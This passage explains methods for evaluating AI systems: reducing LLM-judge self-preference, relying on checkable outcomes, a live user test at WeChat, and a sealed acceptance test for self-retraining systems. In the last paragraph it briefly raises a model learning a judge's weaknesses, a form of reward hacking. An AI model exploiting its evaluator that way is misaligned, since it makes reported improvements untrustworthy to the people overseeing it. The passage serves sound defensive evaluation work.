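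Changing the grading prompt can partly reduce self-preference. Yang, Hu and colleagues had strongly biased judges compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then took the majority verdict. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5%.

When a task has a checkable outcome, a team can often do without the judge's opinion. It can run a program's tests, compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, or see whether a customer's refund went through. WeChat tested a DynamicRubric-trained model on real search users and found significant increases in searches, time spent and positive reactions. These results don't depend on the judge that trained the model, but they don't measure quality directly, because people may also spend longer on an answer they find confusing.

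The sealed test offers more protection for a system that keeps retraining itself. It runs the old and new versions under the same hidden conditions and accepts the new one only if a confidence interval for the average improvement lies entirely above zero. If the evidence is still unclear when the testing budget runs out, the old version stays. When tried on versions of a driving system already known to be better or worse, the test accepted 11 of the 12 better versions and none of the 59 worse ones.

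Huang and colleagues set the chance of a wrong decision at no more than 5% per update, so a team should expect at most one wrong decision in every 20 updates. The guarantee covers only errors measured against the sealed judge's scores. In the simulations, that judge was either a formula for scoring driving or a direct check of whether the robot had succeeded. If a team used a language model instead, keeping it out of training would stop the target model from learning its weaknesses, but its scores could still be biased towards a related model.
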